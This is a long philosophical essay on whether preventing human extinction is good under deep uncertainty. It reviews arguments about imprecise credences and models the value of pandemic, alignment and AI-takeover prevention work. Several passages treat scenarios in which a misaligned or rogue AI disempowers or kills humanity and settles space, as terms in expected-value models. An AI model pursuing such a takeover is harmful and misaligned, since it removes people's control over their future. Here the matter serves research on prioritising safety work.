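Having no idea is different from having a credence of 50%, though people often equate the two. A credence of 50% can be enough to decide what to do. If you think D is equally likely to be +0.67 or −0.34, its expected value is about +0.17, and you should favour survival. Someone whose view of D is indeterminate has no such guidance, and the extra 0.1 doesn't provide it.

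Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes cases where you prefer an improved version of A to A, and an improved version of B to B, but have no preference between A and the improved B, or between B and the improved A. For example, many people can't rank two very different careers, and adding £100 a year to the salary of one doesn't change that.

Buhler makes the related point that if you bet repeatedly on a fair coin, you can expect to win half the time. You can't expect this when betting on whether another civilisation would do better than ours, because the reasons on each side aren't enough to work out how often you would win.

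### The case for indeterminacy

Mogensen starts by comparing two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to give a critically ill child a special experience. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it achieves something as good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197. Almost anyone would say the nets do more good.

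The comparison changes when we include indirect effects. When fewer children die, parents tend to have fewer children. Some studies find that this fully offsets the lives saved, and others find only a partial offset, so we don't know whether the nets make the population larger or smaller. We also don't know which would be better, since a larger population puts more strain on nature but produces more inventions. Any of these changes might slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction. On Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in the future, even a change in this risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could matter more than the children saved.

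Mogensen concludes that at least one reasonable probability function ranks Make-A-Wish above the bed nets, so under the unanimity rule an impartial altruist need not prefer the bed nets. He expects a similar conclusion to hold for work to prevent extinction, because we have no good evidence that it achieves its ultimate aims and no prospect of getting any.

He admits that he can't prove that a rational person's credences must be spread so widely, and that he relies largely on intuition. He is even inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities are correct, but he doesn't know how to defend them without understating how uncertain we are.

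Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, thinks that Mogensen himself understates the case for imprecise credences. *Maximal Cluelessness* leaves out both what aliens would do in our place and undiscovered crucial considerations, which makes it easier for sceptics to claim that our credences aren't so imprecise. The example supports Buhler on aliens, because uncertainty about a is enough to leave the sign open even though the example fixes h at a positive value and ignores unknown factors.

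In June 2026, DiGiovanni restated his own argument as three premises:

- **Normative.** To justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, we must have reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
- **Conceptual.** If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to expect that this idealised self would rank the first action higher, lower or equal. We should then neither assign precise expected values nor force ourselves to make a best guess.
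- **Empirical.** Our understanding of any two actions really is that coarse, at least because of all the possibilities we haven't thought of or have pictured only in outline.

He concludes that we aren't justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. The argument doesn't affect other reasons for acting, such as the wrongness of lying. It also doesn't depend on representing beliefs as sets of probability functions, since someone who rejects that model could still accept that we have no indication of what the idealised self would say.

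The normative premise requires only an expectation of how the idealised self would value an action, not knowledge. If, for every x, we had exactly as much reason to think the idealised self would value an action at +x as at −x, we should expect its value to be zero. DiGiovanni denies that we are in this position, because we have no reason to think the unknown factors cancel out.

### How wide the range should be

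DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, quotes Greaves and MacAskill's view that no reasonable set of probability functions contains even one on which work to reduce AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. A function on which the work does harm would be even further from what they consider reasonable. DiGiovanni answers that they greatly underestimate how easily such work could backfire.

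Whether they are right may depend on the catastrophe. In our example, a member who thinks that preventing an extinction-level pandemic does harm has to believe only that aliens would do about 20% better than us. We have no evidence that rules this out. A member who thinks that preventing an AI takeover does harm has to believe that the AI would use space better than humans would, at least if the AI is certain to spread. That is a stranger view, but some people who focus on suffering come close to it. For Greaves and MacAskill to be right, the work must also succeed, since a project meant to bring about the right outcome can make it less likely.

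There is no accepted theory of which credence functions belong on the committee. Roger White put forward the principle that your credences should cover every chance that your evidence leaves open. James Joyce found a counterexample, which Mogensen recounts. Someone draws a coin at random from an urn, and you know only that for every coin biased towards one side, there is another equally biased towards the other. The coin drawn could have any bias, but your credence in heads should still be exactly one half.

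So a value of *a* doesn't belong in the set just because it is possible. Mogensen thinks the intuition in favour of a wide set is strong enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who wants a narrow one. Greaves and MacAskill have the opposite intuition, and neither side has a rule that would settle the disagreement.

### Having to choose anyway

Soares objects that every decision in life is a kind of bet. Delaying or gathering information is also a choice, and when we act, we have to turn our uncertainty into a decision. If someone held a gun to your head and made you pick a precise minute in a guessing game, you would give your best guess, however ridiculous it felt.

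DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose doesn't mean you have an impartial reason for your choice. This seems correct. A shopper who has to take one of two identical tins will take one, but not because it is better. Soares is still right that something has to settle the choice, and DiGiovanni accepts this. He thinks other values can settle it when impartial ones can't.

That answer also affects a practical argument that Toby Crisford considers in *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026). The argument is that if DiGiovanni is right, we have no good reason to choose one action over another, so we lose nothing by assuming he is wrong. Crisford finds this convincing but limited. If we have other kinds of reasons, we may lose something by ignoring DiGiovanni's argument, because we could act on a worthless impartial calculation instead of those reasons.

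Another objection is that people who refuse to give a precise number are merely uncomfortable with committing to one. DiGiovanni answers that the problem with picking a number is that it would be arbitrary, not that it would be difficult. The height of a distant tower may be hard to guess, but seeing the tower gives you some basis for a guess. In our example, choosing 0.65 instead of 0.5 for a reverses the verdict, and we have no reason to favour either number unless we accept the mediocrity principle.

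*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) discusses the alternative of estimating every effect, adding up the estimates and choosing whatever is best in expectation. Greaves allows that this may be correct in the end, while Mogensen calls it naive. Lewis favours precise estimates for the practical reason that people like us make better decisions when they try to maximise expected value with definite numbers. Shulman also rejects imprecise credences, because coarser credences lead to worse predictions and decisions.

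DiGiovanni thinks this begs the question. To find out which method leads to better decisions, we would have to compare the methods' average results across many decisions, and those averages require a precise weight for each kind of decision. The objection has little force for forecasts that come true or fail within a year, because we can count how often each method gets them right. But we have no such results for decisions about the far future, so Lewis and Shulman have to assume that success at short-term forecasting carries over.

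Ben West suggests in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026) that when a new argument changes our minds, we often already knew the relevant facts but hadn't combined them. Our estimates are then like the provisional output of an unfinished calculation, which changes as we keep calculating but is still useful in the meantime. But we still need a starting estimate. If you haven't calculated the thousandth digit of pi, you can give a credence of 50% to its being even, because half of the ten digits are even and you have no reason to favour any of them. We have no such list of equally likely values for D.

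### Whether intuitions carry any information

Lewis's point that a guess is useful if it is even slightly better than chance holds for someone whose credence that survival is good starts at exactly 50%. If their intuition favours survival, and such intuitions are right 51% of the time, their credence rises to 51%. But if a committee's credences range from 30% to 70%, the same intuition shifts that range only to 31% to 71%. The intuition would have to be right more than 70% of the time to bring every member above 50%.

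DiGiovanni argues that appealing to a further intuition about which members deserve more weight raises the same problem, because we would then have to decide how far to trust that intuition.

Buhler doubts that these intuitions are better than chance. In *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, Buhler argues that our beliefs about which actions improve the far future depend on judgement calls, such as how valuable a galactic civilisation would be. Evolution never put people at a disadvantage for getting those calls wrong, as it did for misjudging a predator. Buhler concludes that we aren't warranted in holding any definite belief about what would improve the far future.

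Buhler points out that the ability to influence the future is different from the ability to make it morally better. This answers the possible objection that evolution would favour people with good judgement about the future because they have more lasting influence. He also thinks we have no reason to assume that good judgement about the far future is a by-product of some trait that evolution did favour, which would be a lucky coincidence. He adds that evolution may have favoured optimism about the future because it made people want to survive and have children. If so, the belief that humanity's survival is good would be especially suspect.

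One reader, Michael St Jules, questioned whether the conclusion follows. He noted that the argument needs unstated premises, such as that a belief is warranted only if something in the past selected against errors of that kind. Some philosophers hold that you have some justification for believing something simply because it seems true to you. Buhler replied that he had assumed this view is false. So the argument works only for people who think a warranted belief needs some link to the truth.

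Other critics objected to the first premise. One compared the question to the 2024 US presidential election. Well-informed people disagreed about who would win, partly because of intuitions they couldn't explain, but nobody concluded that they had to suspend judgement. Buhler accepts that election forecasts rest on judgement calls but replies that, unlike in the case of existential risk, some forecasters have a record of getting elections right, so we have evidence that their intuitions work.

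Buhler then imagined that the critic is 53% confident that teaching altruistic people about longtermism does good, while an equally able person who knows the same arguments is 45% confident. If Buhler's premise about evolution is right, he sees no reason to trust either number more than a random guess. The critic replied that each person could act on their own credence, and that they might even make a deal, but granted that neither would know what to do if both ought to suspend judgement. For the critic, the dispute therefore seems to depend on whether rational people need precise credences, whereas Buhler thinks it depends on the premise about evolution.

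Evolution also seems less important here than feedback. Understanding topology never helped our ancestors survive or reproduce, yet mathematicians have good intuitions about it because they can check proofs and learn from mistakes. Buhler could accept this and drop evolution from the argument, relying instead on the claim that nobody has ever learned whether a judgement about the value of the far future was right. That version is simpler and harder to answer, although it gives us a reason not to trust these judgements rather than a reason to think they are wrong.

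### Whether having no preference is irrational

Some philosophers argue that people with incomplete preferences can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose you have no preference between funding pandemic prevention and funding a museum, even if someone adds £1,000 to the pandemic grant. The unanimity rule permits you to swap the larger pandemic grant for the museum grant. It also permits you to swap the museum grant for the pandemic grant without the extra £1,000, so you can lose £1,000 by making two permitted swaps.

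DiGiovanni answers that this argument relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that your choice now should depend only on what lies ahead, not on options you have already passed up. If you reject the principle, you can refuse the second swap because you already gave up the larger grant. The drawback is that two people with the same options may have to choose differently because of their pasts, which resembles letting money you have already spent affect what you do next. DiGiovanni finds separability far less plausible than his own normative premise. The unanimity rule also never requires anyone to swap, so a careful person can avoid the loss.

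Elga's argument against imprecise credences is similar. Suppose your credences in some claim run from 0.3 to 0.7, and you know that someone will offer you two bets in a row. One pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees you $5. But each bet's expected value runs from −$2.50 to +$7.50, so the unanimity rule lets you refuse both. Mogensen grants that this is a drawback. To call the refusals irrational, a defender of the rule has to say that a series of choices can be irrational even if each choice in it is rational. We could also apply the rule to whole plans, which would rule out refusing both bets, since every member of the committee prefers taking both to taking neither.

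Hare raises a different difficulty. You have no preference between A and B, and a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes each goes in. Someone then adds a dollar to the left box. Both boxes have the same chance of containing A, so the left box seems better. But you know that if you looked inside, you would have no preference between the boxes, because a dollar isn't enough to decide between A and B. You can either take the extra dollar or defer to what you would think if you were better informed.

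In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) develop a related conflict into a general argument against incomparable values. They show that, given some plausible assumptions, incomparability makes two attractive principles conflict. One is that a gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The other is roughly that a gamble is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

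For example, suppose nobody can rank a life as an artist against a life as a scientist, even if one of them is slightly improved. In the first gamble, a coin toss makes Ann and Bob either both artists with slightly improved lives or both scientists with slightly improved lives. In the second, the toss decides which of them becomes an ordinary artist and which an ordinary scientist. Each person has better prospects in the first gamble. But whichever outcomes of the two gambles we compare, one person is slightly better off in the first, and the other person's two lives can't be ranked. So no outcome of the first gamble is clearly better than any outcome of the second.

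DiGiovanni replies that such principles don't tell us which option has better expected consequences, or why, so they can't justify an impartial preference. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026) points out that DiGiovanni's own normative premise is about the verdict of a better-informed evaluator, and lets us reach that verdict indirectly. If so, principles about deferring to better-informed evaluators are relevant. DiGiovanni acknowledges that his main series of posts doesn't directly address this objection. It is one of the more promising objections, but critics would still have to show that such a principle favours either survival or extinction.

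### Whether one dissenter should be enough

If a million members of the committee think that survival is much better and one thinks it is slightly worse, the unanimity rule gives no verdict. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), Vinding argues that preferences should come in degrees instead. One formula takes the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges and divides it by half the sum of their widths. In our example, survival is worth 0.5 and extinction is worth between −0.17 and 0.84, with a midpoint of 0.34. The formula gives about 0.33 in favour of survival, and the extra benefit of 0.1 raises this to about 0.52.

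One reader replied that each committee member is just one way of filling in what the evidence leaves open, so it doesn't matter how many are on each side. Vinding answered that there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probability functions. An extreme member may be on the committee only because of where someone drew the line, and that choice alone shouldn't decide the outcome.

Jesse Clifton, one of the competition's judges, pointed out that the midpoint formula can reverse its ranking of two options when we add the same thing to both. Suppose four members value A at 1, −1, −1 and −1, and B at 0, 0, 0 and −2. The midpoints are 0 and −1, so A wins. If we then add something that neither option affects, and the members value it at −1, −1, 1 and 1, A's midpoint falls to −1 and B's rises to 0, so B wins. Vinding, who supplied these numbers, thinks the reversal may be acceptable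 because we care about total outcomes. But it is awkward for an impartial view of the whole universe, because the choice between survival and extinction could then depend on the value of galaxies that neither could affect.

DiGiovanni has some sympathy with the criticism of unanimity, but doubts that the ends of the range are clear enough for the formula to work. In our example, raising the upper limit of a from 1 to 1.4 reverses the formula's result. Vinding expects a graded rule to leave fewer cases undecided than unanimity does, and thinks the arguments for some strategies are clearly stronger than those against. So they still disagree about whether a graded rule would help with practical decisions, even if it is better in principle.

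Elliott Thornley's winning essay in the same competition works within the unanimity rule instead. Suppose one member values three options at 10, 0 and 3, and another values them at 0, 10 and 3. Neither member thinks the third option is best, but the rule permits it, because neither of the other options beats it for both members. A coin toss between the first two options does beat it, since both members value the toss at 5. So even someone who accepts the rule can sometimes justify an impartial preference, contrary to DiGiovanni's conclusion. Aldred and Tremlett report that Clifton found the argument neat but not very persuasive, because an option that one member considers best may look terrible to another. He also doubts that we can identify the options the argument would rule out.

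### Whether the argument proves too much

Ngo's charge that the argument proves too much raises the question of where preferences stop being justified. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a short story by Buhler, addresses this question. Each station on the line is a decision, and passengers should get off before their preferences become arbitrary. At the first station, assuming that human extinction is bad, you decide whether to press a button that is certain to cause it. Later you can stop a superintelligent AI whose goal is to kill everyone, then a group of bioengineers with the same goal, then a nuclear first strike. The first realistic choice, much further on, is whether to try to persuade the US government to take the existential risk from nuclear weapons more seriously.

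Each further step in the argument makes it more likely that an action will backfire. Putting out every small forest fire can make later fires worse, and a civilisation that survives a disaster might be better prepared for the next one. This hardly matters for a superintelligent AI that would probably kill everyone, but it matters more for nuclear war, which some people would probably survive. A government that takes nuclear risks more seriously might also become more suspicious of its rivals and readier to retaliate. The character who explains the argument always stops following it well before the first realistic step, but can't say exactly where the limit is.

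One reader objected that the button is an easy case only because we are told its consequences in advance. If our only evidence of a catastrophe were the button's label, which might be false, the case would no longer be clear. Buhler answered with the example of the superintelligent AI, which might fail but probably wouldn't. We seem justified in stopping it without knowing exactly what would happen. The reader thought this case was less secure, because it works only if we already have some understanding of the long-term effects.

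DiGiovanni thinks we are probably clueless about every comparison we actually face, and the story doesn't refute that. It refutes only the more extreme view that nobody could be justified in any impartial preference, even in an imaginary case. The vague border isn't a serious problem for him either. In our example, someone who can rule out any value of a above 0.3 has a clear verdict, and someone who can't rule out 1 has none. The vagueness matters only to people whose upper limit for a is near 0.6. To refute DiGiovanni, a critic needs at least one real choice that is clearly on the side of the border with a verdict.

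## Applying the test to particular interventions

A donor who decides that survival is good still has to choose what to fund, such as vaccine research, a treaty or a team that studies AI. Each of these changes the probabilities of several outcomes at once, so the sign of D is only part of what we need to know about any project.

### Two tests for a project

DiGiovanni judges projects by two tests, and credits Anni Leskelä with the framing. A project has outcome robustness if moving the world towards its target would make things better. It has implementation robustness if it would move the world that way without causing enough other harm to outweigh the benefit. The same tests apply to medicines. Lower blood pressure may be good for a patient, but a drug meant to lower it may fail, or may damage the kidneys.

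To apply both tests at once, we can list the possible outcomes and add up

**change in the outcome's probability × value of the outcome**

In the crowded universe of the earlier examples, h and a are both 1 and r is 0.84, so a human future is worth 1 per unit and extinction leaves 0.84 to others. Suppose a misaligned AI that spreads would produce nothing of value. A programme against pandemics lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, a gain of 0.001 × 0.16, or 0.00016. But it also hires people who would have worked on AI safety, which raises the risk of an AI takeover by 0.02 percentage points, a loss of 0.0002. The programme does slightly more harm than good, although it removes five times as much risk as it adds.

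In an empty universe, the same programme would gain 0.001 and lose 0.0002, so it would clearly be worth funding. If the universe is crowded, smaller side effects are enough to make the programme do more harm than good.

### Riché's four programmes

In 2025, Riché built a small model to compare four idealised programmes:

- preventing extinction by pandemic or nuclear war, which makes it more likely that a civilisation from Earth spreads into space
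- raising the chance that this civilisation is aligned, given that it spreads
- raising the joint chance that it spreads and is aligned, which is roughly what Riché thinks AI safety researchers aim for now
- lowering the chance that a misaligned AI spreads

A civilisation from Earth can be human or artificial here. Its future is worth 1 if it is aligned and 0 if it is misaligned. If nothing from Earth spreads, other civilisations take most of the space and produce 75% of the value we should have expected from Earth's civilisation.

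The 0.75 is Riché's estimate of r·a/h. Riché multiplied 84%, the share of our territory that others would settle, by 0.9, their value per unit compared with ours. The 0.9 was a cautious choice, since Riché's best guess was between 0.95 and 0.99, based on the argument that civilisations resemble each other.

In Riché's optimistic scenario, alignment succeeds with probability 0.5. An aligned civilisation always spreads, while a misaligned AI spreads half the time. The probability that something from Earth spreads is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the probability that it is aligned, given that it spreads, is 0.5/0.75 = 2/3.

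If the universe is otherwise empty, raising our chance of spreading is worth 2/3 for each unit of probability. If others would replace us, the space we left would be worth 0.75 × 2/3, or 1/2, so the gain falls to 2/3 − 1/2, or 1/6.

Turning a misaligned civilisation that spreads into an aligned one is worth 1 whether or not there are aliens, because Earth's civilisation takes the space either way. Keeping a misaligned AI from spreading is worth nothing in an empty universe, but 1/2 if other civilisations would use the space. For the joint programme, Riché splits the effort evenly between spreading and alignment, which gives 0.83 in an empty universe and 0.58 if other civilisations would use the space.

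These figures assume that changing a probability by one percentage point is equally hard whatever its starting value. Riché prefers to assume that probabilities near 50% are the easiest to change, and so multiplies each result by p(1 − p), where p is the probability affected by the programme. The table shows these adjusted results. The pessimistic scenario lowers the chance of alignment to 1% and keeps everything else the same.

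| Programme | Optimistic, no replacement | Optimistic, ratio 0.75 | Pessimistic, no replacement | Pessimistic, ratio 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Alignment, given spreading | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Spreading and alignment jointly | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Keeping a misaligned AI from spreading | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.004 |

Preventing extinction loses three quarters of its value in both scenarios and drops from third place to last. This could matter to grant-makers such as Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, which by Riché's estimate put 4.0% of its 2024 grants into biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and 18.4% into risks from advanced AI. This doesn't imply that a funder should cut its biosecurity share by three quarters, because the model doesn't count the people alive now, whom a pandemic would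 kill.

The ratio of 0.75 is also much less certain than it looks in the table. Riché's 80% interval for the aliens' value per unit runs from a quarter of ours to twice ours. If their value per unit is twice ours, the ratio is 1.68, and preventing extinction in the optimistic scenario is worth about −0.45 instead of 1/6, before any adjustment for difficulty.

In the pessimistic scenario, the expected value from Earth is only 0.02, since whatever spreads from here will almost certainly be misaligned. The model assumes that aliens produce 75% of that value, which means they fail nearly as often as we do. But we might be unusually bad at alignment. If the space we left would still be worth 1/2, as in the optimistic scenario, preventing extinction would be worth 0.02 − 0.5, or −0.48. Riché accepts that people who think humanity is especially bad at alignment should use a ratio above 0.75, possibly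 above 1.

The high score for alignment depends on holding the chance of spreading fixed, which real projects can't easily do. Work that makes AI aligned also makes it more likely to spread, because in this model a misaligned AI often doesn't spread. Half of the misaligned futures that such work prevents would have been worth 0, and the other half would have left the space to others and been worth 1/2. The average gain in the optimistic scenario therefore falls from 1 to 0.75, but that is still more than four times the gain from preventing extinction.

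Keeping a misaligned AI from spreading looks good only if that AI would waste the space, which Barnett doubts, as described earlier. In the optimistic scenario with replacement, the programme becomes harmful if a misaligned AI would produce more than two thirds as much value as an aligned civilisation.

Riché also raises the possibility that some AI safety work does harm by stopping only weak AIs. An early AI might be able to destroy humanity before it could survive alone, for instance because machines could do most intellectual work but not yet the manual work that keeps power stations running. Such a disaster would leave space open to alien civilizations. If we prevent it, a stronger AI may later take control and could spread through space.

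With the optimistic numbers, a disaster caused by a weak AI leaves an expected value of 1/2. If the stronger AI would be aligned with probability q and would spread either way, preventing the earlier disaster is worth q − 1/2, which is negative if alignment is more likely to fail than succeed. Riché thinks this is unlikely to reverse the overall value of such work. The example also assumes that people learn nothing from narrowly escaping the disaster, but the scare could well raise q.

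### A project that might backfire

In Riché's model, each programme moves its target in the intended direction. DiGiovanni drops that assumption in a case study of a project meant to stop AI from taking power away from humans. For each of four long-run outcomes, he gives a range for the project's effect on its probability and another for how good the outcome would be.

| Outcome | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value |
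|---|---|---|
| Rogue: an AI that disempowered humans settles space | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent: fairly benevolent humans fix their values for good and settle space | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent: fairly malevolent humans do so | Whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other: everything else, including a catastrophe after which aliens settle the space | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

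The project could raise the risk it is meant to reduce, for example by making AI companies complacent or drawing people away from more effective work. It could also affect how companies and countries race to build AI, and so contribute to a war fought with new weapons. The values are uncertain partly because people might cooperate less well than AIs, or reflect less before settling on their values.

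DiGiovanni says that he made the numbers up, and that his point is that we have no evidence for narrower ranges. He then shows three pairs of estimates within these ranges. In each pair, one change reverses the sign.

| What changes | Net effect before | Net effect after |
|---|---|---|
| The value of Benevolent falls from 2 to 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The project raises the chance of Rogue by 0.5 points instead of lowering it by 0.5 | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
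| Most of the probability taken from Rogue goes to Other instead of Benevolent | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

In the top row, the project lowers the chance of Rogue by 2 percentage points, of which 1 goes to Benevolent, 0.9 to Other and 0.1 to Malevolent. Rogue is worth 0.7, Other 0 and Malevolent −0.2. If Benevolent is worth 2, the net effect is −0.014 + 0.020 − 0.0002 = +0.0058.

DiGiovanni uses this pair to show what happens if we don't know whether a benevolent human future is better than a rogue one. But the project can do harm even if its supporters are right about which of the two is better. With the same probabilities, it does harm when Benevolent is worth 1.4, twice as much as Rogue, because nearly half of the probability it takes from Rogue goes to Other, which is worth nothing.

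In the middle row, Rogue is worth nothing, but making it more likely does so much harm because Other, which is worth 0.5, loses 2 points of probability instead of 1. Someone who expected decent aliens to inherit an empty Earth's share of space could assign these values. In the bottom row, Other is worse than Rogue, so at least 37.5% of the probability that the project takes from Rogue has to go to Benevolent.

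The pairs show that the sign can flip within the ranges, but not that every part of the ranges is reasonable. Someone with firmer views could rule out many of the cases where it flips. If you are confident that a rogue future would be worth nothing and that no other likely outcome would be worse, a project can do harm only by making the rogue outcome more likely or by shifting probability from better to worse outcomes among the others. You would then have passed the outcome test and would need evidence only about implementation.

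DiGiovanni doubts the common assumption that trying to reduce a risk usually reduces it, for the same reason that he doubts other lessons from small, familiar problems. But researchers can observe some intermediate effects. For example, they can check for complacency by looking at whether companies that adopt a safety measure cut back on others.

Even with good information about the probabilities, we might not know whether a project does good. In another example, DiGiovanni supposes that a project is certain to move 10 percentage points of probability from Rogue to Benevolent and 1 point from Rogue to Malevolent, and that we know Benevolent is the best of the three and Malevolent the worst. The project still does harm in expectation if the gap in value between Rogue and Malevolent is more than ten times the gap between Benevolent and Rogue. If Benevolent is worth 0.75, Rogue 0.7 and Malevolent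 −0.5, for instance, the project gains 0.005 and loses 0.012 in expected value.

A project can also have side effects by displacing what other people would have done. Suppose every member of the committee values your project at +1, but it hires the staff of another project, which some members value at −3 and others at +4. After subtracting the value of the displaced project, members value yours at between −3 and +4, so it is no longer robustly good. DiGiovanni accepts this consequence of the unanimity rule, but it makes the rule very demanding, since nearly every project employs people who would otherwise have done something else with uncertain effects.

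### Whether lock-in makes effects foreseeable

Christian Tarsney suggests a way to avoid most of this forecasting, as do Greaves and MacAskill. The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace. But a few events might soon put civilisation into a state that it never leaves, such as extinction or permanent rule by an AI. If we change the chance of such an event, the effect lasts, and we only have to predict what happens up to the event and judge which state is better.

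This shortens the forecast from billions of years to perhaps a few decades. It may even be short enough for people to forecast with some skill. Tetlock's experts did better than chance up to about five years ahead, and some important decisions about AI may be no further away than that. DiGiovanni considers the argument one of the strongest replies to him, at least in theory.

However, persistence makes an effect larger without showing whether it is good or bad. If a locked-in future could be 1 unit per century better or worse than the alternative, and it lasts ten million centuries, the total difference could be ten million units in either direction. DiGiovanni adds that such events have no precedent, that nobody has experience of shaping the values of a superintelligent agent, and that a project aimed at one kind of lock-in also changes the chances of others. For example, helping the United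 States win a race to build AI might spread liberal democratic values but might also raise the risk that the AI is misaligned.

How much the argument helps depends on which states we compare. It works well for extinction if we set r close to zero and are confident that h is positive. For extinction in a crowded universe, or for an AI takeover, we still have to compare h with a or m, and lock-in doesn't help with that comparison.

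The argument seems strongest when both states are human futures that differ in one familiar way. A permanent dictatorship that tortures its opponents is worse than an otherwise similar society that doesn't, whatever aliens are like. DiGiovanni could reply that the two societies would also differ in countless unfamiliar ways over a billion years. They would, but we would still have one clear reason to prefer the society without torture, and we would need some reason to think that the unfamiliar differences favor the dictatorship.

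Many projects also affect events that wouldn't lock in a long-term outcome. Most pandemics and nuclear wars would leave survivors, who might rebuild and then make the important decisions. Preventing such a disaster changes who makes those decisions, when, and in what political climate. These effects are harder to trace than those of extinction, and they may account for most of a pandemic programme's influence on the distant future.

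### The Existential Choices debate

In March 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum spent a week debating whether to prioritise survival or the quality of the future. They voted on the statement, given in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett 2025), that extra effort is better spent on "reducing the chance of our extinction" than on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Voters placed themselves on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and could explain their choice.

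The votes are hard to interpret because "our" referred to all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including AI. In a comment reproduced in *existential choices debate week*, MacAskill distinguished human extinction from total extinction. If an AI killed everyone and built its own civilisation, that wouldn't be total extinction, so most AI safety work would count as improving futures in which "we" survive. Someone who thought saving humans from AI was the world's most important task should therefore have voted against the statement.

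William Kiely, who fairly strongly agreed with the statement, deliberately ignored the definition because it departed so far from the ordinary meaning. Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted the definition and disagreed with the statement, because he thought AI risk deserves the most attention and mostly concerns the value of futures without extinction. He thought war was the main threat of total extinction. Two people using different definitions could therefore vote on opposite sides and still fund the same project.

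Those who favoured preventing extinction often did so because they doubted that anyone could improve the distant future in other ways. One voter, Buck, thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Tremlett agreed about tractability and also argued that we should hesitate to impose our vision of the future, because people a century ago would have found nothing wrong with visions that seem bad to us. Tremlett added that most moral views, by contrast, support preventing extinction. Kenneth Diao objected that this reasoning defeats itself, because if each generation's vision tends to be bad, the future we save may be bad too. This objection goes too far, since people who avoid imposing a vision leave later generations room to find a better one. But Tremlett's argument does depend on later generations being free to choose.

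By contrast, the participant zdgroff thought that the value of a surviving future was positive but not robustly so, and that improving that future was more robustly positive, if it could be done. John Salter thought that the far future was bad on average on our current path, and that preventing extinction would therefore multiply the harm. Another user asked why Salter didn't then favour raising extinction risk. Salter replied that this would be hard without breaking good rules, such as not lying and not killing people.

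David Mathers wrote, "I genuinely have no idea." DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer from an impartial perspective.

Some participants in *existential choices debate week* rejected the choice between survival and quality. One argued that few interventions differ predictably in which of the two they help, and that existential-risk work in the broad sense naturally improves both. Another thought that activities serving both purposes had more leverage than those aimed only at a better future. Preventing an AI takeover serves both, since a takeover could kill people or leave them alive in a much worse world. But a project with both purposes can also fail in both ways. If h is negative, for example, the project's effect on survival may count against it.

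### What would reverse each kind of work

Unlike the other interventions, work to improve surviving futures doesn't require h to be positive. Raising h from −1 to −0.8 is as good as raising it from 1 to 1.2. The value of this work also hardly depends on what aliens would do with the space, since our descendants occupy it with or without the improvement. *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* gives the example of ensuring that future people have correct moral views about digital beings. This goal is plainly good, but we would have to know which views are correct and how to make them last, and a campaign that locked in the wrong ones could do enormous damage.

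Work that reduces extreme suffering without reducing happiness is good for every positive value of w, the weight that suffering gets against happiness, so it avoids the dispute over what w should be. If the work also reduces happiness, its value depends on w. For example, a safeguard that prevents 0.1 units of suffering per unit of resources but loses 0.3 units of happiness is worth having if w is more than 3. Even a safeguard that doesn't reduce happiness could backfire if it made our descendants easier to threaten.

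| Intervention | What its value depends on | What would reverse its sign |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction by pandemic or nuclear war | h − r·a, plus E and X; if some people would survive anyway, how well they would rebuild | Other civilisations doing more than 1/r times as well as us, when h is positive; a bad human future, unless others would do worse enough; a small rise in the risk of an AI takeover |
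| AI alignment | h − m if a misaligned AI would certainly spread; also r·a if it might not | A misaligned AI using space better than humans would; aligned AI in the hands of malevolent people; work that speeds up dangerous AI more than it makes AI safe |
| Improving surviving futures | The change in h, the chance of survival and how long the change lasts | Locking in mistaken values; a rise in extinction risk that outweighs the improvement |
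| Reducing extreme suffering | How much suffering h, m and E contain; w, if preventing it costs happiness | Making threats of suffering more effective; giving up more happiness than the prevented suffering outweighs |

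## Deciding what to do if the sign stays indeterminate

Someone who has worked through every term of D and still can't tell whether it is positive may have to decide anyway whether to fund a vaccine programme or take a job in AI safety. They could look for an impartial reason that doesn't depend on knowing the sign of D, count only some of the consequences, or rely on reasons that aren't impartial.

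### Leaving the question to wiser successors

According to the option-value argument, we should survive now and let people who know more decide what to do with the future, because extinction would permanently remove that choice. If our descendants concluded that settling space would do harm, they could stay at home, and others would get the same territory as if humanity had died out.

Suppose one member of the committee thinks there is a 40% chance that D is +1 if our descendants settle space, and a 60% chance that it is −1. If nobody ever reconsiders, the expected value of D is −0.2. Now let s be the chance that, when settling space would be bad, our descendants realise this and stay at home, which makes D zero. The expected value of survival is then

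**0.4 − 0.6 × (1 − s) = 0.6s − 0.2**

which is positive if s is above 1/3. A gloomier member, who thinks there is only a 10% chance that D is +1, needs s to be above 8/9. So the argument may persuade a moderate pessimist, but it makes survival robustly good only if our descendants are extremely reliable.

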